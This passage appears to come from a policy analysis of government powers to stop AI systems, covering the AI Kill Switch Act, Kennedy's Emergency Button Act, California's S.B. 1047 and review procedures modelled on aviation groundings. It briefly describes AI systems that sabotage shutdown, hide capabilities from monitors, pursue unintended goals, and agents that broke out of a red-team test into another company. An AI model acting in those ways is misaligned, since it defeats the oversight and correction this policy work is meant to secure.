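However, a survey of AI instruments leaves out general laws, and the order to Anthropic was issued under one of those. Governments can also use laws on product safety, data protection or medical devices. A determined government can therefore do more than the seven instruments allow. But general laws were not written for stopping AI systems and can fit that purpose badly, as the attempt to sort Anthropic's customers by nationality showed.

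Perez's study of incidents, described earlier, found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of cases. The missing element was mostly technical in incidents involving AI agents or physical harm. Two language models from different developers classified the incidents separately, under rules that Perez had fixed beforehand.

These results deserve some caution because the models had to infer from incident records whether somebody could have stopped a system when nobody did. A record may not mention that an authority had the power to act and chose not to. Two models can also make the same mistake, since developers train them on much the same text.

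If the finding about agents is right, a new power to order a stop would often achieve nothing, because the company ordered to stop its system would be unable to do so. A law would also have to require companies to have a way to stop their systems.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill before Congress, H.R. 9917, would do both. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The version on Lieu's website, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is a draft from ten days earlier.

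The bill covers an AI system if it took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices, and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions every year.

Companies would have to be able to stop the model from answering requests, end or suspend users' access, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* stresses that the government could not stop a system directly and would have to order the company to do it.

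The department could give an order once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. Any of these would count:

- The system, or somebody else, sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
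- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss of control.

The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check. The company could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day for breaking the Act's other rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At $20 million a day, a company that earned $500 million a year from its system would owe a full year of those earnings after 25 days.

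The wording leaves out several obvious cases. It requires an incident that "has occurred", so the department could not order a stop just because it expected an incident. The Amazon report would probably not have qualified, because it concerned something that Fable 5 might help an attacker do. If the $500 million revenue test applies to each model separately, no newly released model would be covered in its first calendar year. Fable 5, for example, had no revenue in 2025.

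The bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the agents had left the test once they broke into another company, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill still would not cover a model that nobody outside OpenAI could use, unless the department changed the definition.

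In other respects the bill is very broad. An agent that "pursues" an unintended goal could be stealing its own weights, or it could have misread a badly written instruction and booked the wrong lorry. The proportionality requirement should prevent a shutdown in the second case, but a clearer definition would be better than relying on the department's restraint.

By late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise, a member will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a business leaders' group is already urging Democrats to let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

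### The AI Emergency Button Act and California's S.B. 1047

The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let the developer decide when to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked it. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul feared that an open-ended rule would cover search engines and medical software, and he proposed a committee to study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as a delay.

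Kennedy's approach prevents a government from misusing the switch, but a company could still fail to use it. For example, OpenAI could have stopped its agents in June and July, but its staff let them continue.

California came close to requiring a switch two years earlier. S.B. 1047 would have made developers build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" before they began training a model that cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. A full shutdown covered the training, the model and any modified versions, as long as the developer controlled them. It therefore excluded copies that other people had downloaded, which nobody can recall. Operators of large computing clusters would also have had to be able to shut down the resources that a customer was using.

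The bill would not have let any agency order a shutdown directly, although the state's attorney general could have gone to court. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not take into account whether a model was being used in a risky setting. The AI Kill Switch Act has the same weakness, since it also selects systems mainly by cost and revenue.

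### Should a state have this power?

Supporters of letting governments order shutdowns argue that companies shouldn't be the only judges of their own systems. Rep. Ted Lieu's office said in a statement published with the bill that no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut a system down when it escapes human control. A developer that loses revenue with every hour of downtime has a reason to hope an alarm is false. A government doesn't lose that revenue, and it may have intelligence about attackers that the company lacks.

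In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the other argument for June's order, which is about speed. On this view, a fast and sweeping suspension is the cautious choice, because a model can be switched on again but secrets that have reached a hostile government can't be recovered. Officials can therefore stop a dangerous export first and settle the technical questions afterwards.

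But a suspension is cautious only if it does little harm itself. Suppose that withdrawing a model costs its customers $50 million a day, and that officials need three days to investigate a reported flaw. If the flaw is serious, there is a one in ten chance that attackers will use it in those three days and do $5 billion of damage. (The figures are invented.) Withdrawing the model costs $150 million and prevents an expected loss of $500 million if the flaw is serious, so it is worthwhile if the chance of that is above

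150 ÷ 500 = 30 per cent.

If having the company block only requests about hacking would prevent the same damage at a cost of $5 million a day, the threshold would fall to 3 per cent. Weak evidence can justify a narrow order, but a worldwide withdrawal needs much stronger evidence. In June, the government began with a ban on all foreigners and ended by accepting a filter for one technique. It would have done less damage by starting with the filter.

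The damage extends beyond the model's direct customers. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advice from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that companies may depend on a model through sales platforms, programming tools or agents that automatically adopt the newest version. It recommends finding every such connection and checking where its requests go when the model is unavailable. The freight company could switch its agent to an older model the same evening, but it should test that model on its bookings beforehand. The hospital must have its backup ready before any order arrives.

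Political abuse is harder to guard against. Bove (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the June order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. This doesn't prove that officials acted out of spite, and their concern about hacking may have been sincere. But a government can't show that it would have treated a friendlier company the same way if it publishes neither its evidence nor its standards.

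Foreign customers have a further reason to worry, because an American order cut off their access to the models and their own governments had no say. Chip licences raise the same objection, as described earlier. A government's power to stop AI systems will be more acceptable abroad if it targets dangerous uses instead of nationalities.

Anthropic does not oppose the government having the power to stop a model. In its statement on the order, it asked for a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein also thinks that Congress should set standards and a procedure if the government means to switch models on and off. They are right, because without such rules the government would still improvise a power to stop models from other laws, as it did in June.

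Such a law should also apply to more than developers. Perez proposes emergency authority over infrastructure, such as cloud providers, which could help when an agent runs a downloaded model that no developer can withdraw. He would also give supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence, so they don't have to rely on the company's account or a competitor's.

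### Review and return to service

Aviation has much fuller rules for grounding aircraft and returning them to service. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), let the model keep flying with new instructions to pilots. A second crash, in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killed 157. Other countries grounded the aircraft within two days. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, when evidence from the wreckage and satellite tracking suggested the two accidents were similar.

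The FAA's order let aircraft already in the air finish their flights. An order to stop an AI system should likewise let the system finish what it is doing when that is safe. The freight company's agent could then arrange a lorry for the vaccines before losing access to its model, but an agent in the middle of an attack should be stopped immediately.

The 737 MAX stayed grounded in the United States for twenty months. The FAA published the proposed changes for comment, and in November 2020 it set out what airlines had to do before each aircraft could carry passengers again. They had to install Boeing's new flight-control software, move some wiring, test the sensors, retrain the pilots and fly the aircraft once without passengers. Other countries' regulators made their own decisions, some of them much later.

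The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't say what a company ordered to stop an AI system must fix, who would check the repair, or when the order would end. It only lets the company challenge the decision to give the order. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

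The FAA's method needs changes to work for AI. A twenty-month suspension would be far too long for a model that competitors might overtake in six months. Inspectors can test an aircraft against a known fault, but nobody can show that a model has no remaining jailbreaks. Anthropic says that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible, so a government that demanded it would probably never let a suspended model return to service.

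A more practical test is whether the repaired model gives attackers much that they can't get elsewhere. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would score a jailbreak on four points: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. The jailbreak in the Amazon report would apparently have scored low on the first point, since weaker models could do the same work. But the companies benefit from low scores, so a public body should apply the scale and run its own tests.

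An emergency order should expire. For example, a government department could stop a model for seven days on preliminary evidence, but would need to give written reasons and persuade a judge to extend the order. The order should name the fault and the test that must be met before the order is lifted. If part of the evidence has to stay secret, the judge and a technical expert with security clearance could see it on the company's behalf.

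The restart can then happen in stages, as it did in June, when critical-infrastructure defenders got Mythos 5 back before the general public got Fable 5. That order made sense because the defenders had the most to lose without Mythos 5. Each stage should last long enough for monitors to catch a fault that the tests missed, and the company should keep the previous model running until then.
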